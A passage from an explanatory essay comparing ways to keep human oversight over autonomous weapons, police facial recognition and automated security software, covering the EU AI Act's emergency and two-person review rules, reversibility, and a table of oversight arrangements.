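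One sensible feature of the model is that the machine loses authority as uncertainty rises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related rule for AI agents in business and government. A program would learn from the decisions of the person responsible for an agent. The program could then block an action, narrow the agent's authority or require further approval, but it could never give the agent more authority than people had written down beforehand.

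A weapon could follow the same rule. Its software might hold fire if it detected a child near an approved target, but it could not add a new type of target to its list. If the software missed the child, the commander's original limits would still apply. The rule is safest for attacks that can wait, because people may die if a gun wrongly holds fire against an incoming rocket.

### Acting first and asking within 24 hours

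Another option is to let the machine act at once and have somebody judge the action later. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing an imminent threat to life. Even for those, police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, but in some cases the Act allows the use to be judged afterwards.

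Article 5(3), which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, lets police start without authorisation in a justified emergency. They must request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The deadline applies only to the request, so a search may last longer than a day before the authority rules it unjustified. The European Commission's *Recital 35* adds that police must keep urgent use to the absolute minimum and explain why they did not ask earlier.

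Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act also bars anyone from acting on an identification by certain high-risk biometric systems until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. The full text, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the check does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. "Disproportionate" here refers to the burden of the check, not to the harm a wrong match could do. The exception can remove the safeguard in settings where a wrong match may lead to an arrest.

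The two rules also start at different times. The Act's original prohibitions, including the one on live facial recognition, have applied since 2 February 2025. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the two-person check, will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. As of December 2026, police can already rely on the emergency procedure, but the Act does not yet require two people to confirm a match.

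A second person helps only if they make their own judgement. Suppose each reviewer would miss 20 per cent of false matches. If they judge independently, 4 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's answer half the time, 12 per cent do. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so police forces would need to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

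### Acts that people can undo

Later review works best when somebody can reverse the action. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of five criteria for letting security software act by itself, because it limits the harm an error can do. His example is an automatically expiring block on a source of network traffic. An accountable person sets the limits beforehand, the software acts within them at machine speed, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. If the software blocks an innocent customer for half an hour, the company can apologise and correct the setting.

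The consequences have to be reversible as well as the act. An operator can restore a hospital's network connection in seconds, but a patient may have died while it was down. Facial recognition is also only partly reversible, because an innocent person may have spent hours in a cell before police delete the data.

A review after a strike can establish the facts, support compensation or punishment, and perhaps deter the next careless decision, but it comes too late for anyone the strike killed. It can still save other people if it comes quickly. Suppose a fault makes 1 per cent of a system's strikes unlawful and the army carries out 1,000 strikes a day. The fault will have caused 10 unlawful strikes if reviewers find it after one day, and 300 if they find it after 30 days.

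Automatic defences seem to be a counterexample, since intercepting a missile is irreversible. Ghanem would let software take some irreversible actions when there is no time for review, if an independent check can establish that the action is right. His framework concerns computer security, but it fits missile defence fairly well. A second radar can confirm that an object is small, very fast and heading for the ship, and few civilian objects match that description.

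No comparable check can establish that a man reaching into his jacket is about to shoot. Under Ghanem's approach, the machine may not take an action that is outside the agreed limits and cannot wait for approval. An armed police robot would therefore sometimes fail to stop a killer, which is a serious drawback. But reviewing the robot's shots afterwards would not undo its mistakes.

### The arrangements compared

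Armed forces and police can combine these arrangements. The commander in the radar example could authorise the search in advance, have a supervisor watch it and review the strikes the next morning. The table lists each arrangement separately and includes approval of every use of force for comparison.

| Arrangement | Delay at the moment of force | What the person judges | How it fails in armed conflict | How it fails in policing |
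|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each use | Seconds to hours | The particular target and the likely harm, as far as the screen shows them | The target escapes or strikes first, or a hurried officer approves a mistake | Someone dies while the operator decides, or the operator believes a false alert |
| Advance authorisation | None, but minutes to days of work beforehand | The worst strike that could happen within the limits | Civilians arrive or soldiers surrender after activation | Nobody judges whether this particular person is an imminent threat |
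| Veto | None, unless the weapon waits for an objection | Whatever the supervisor notices in time | A distracted supervisor lets a mistaken strike go ahead | Force becomes the default instead of the last resort |
| Software with a limit that people set | Usually a fraction of a second | How much harm to allow for a type of target | The target has lost its value, or the sensors miss people | A casualty limit cannot show that a warning or lesser force would fail |
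| Review afterwards | None | What happened, from the evidence that survives | Unlawful strikes continue until someone finds the fault | Police can end a wrongful search, but not undo a wrongful killing |
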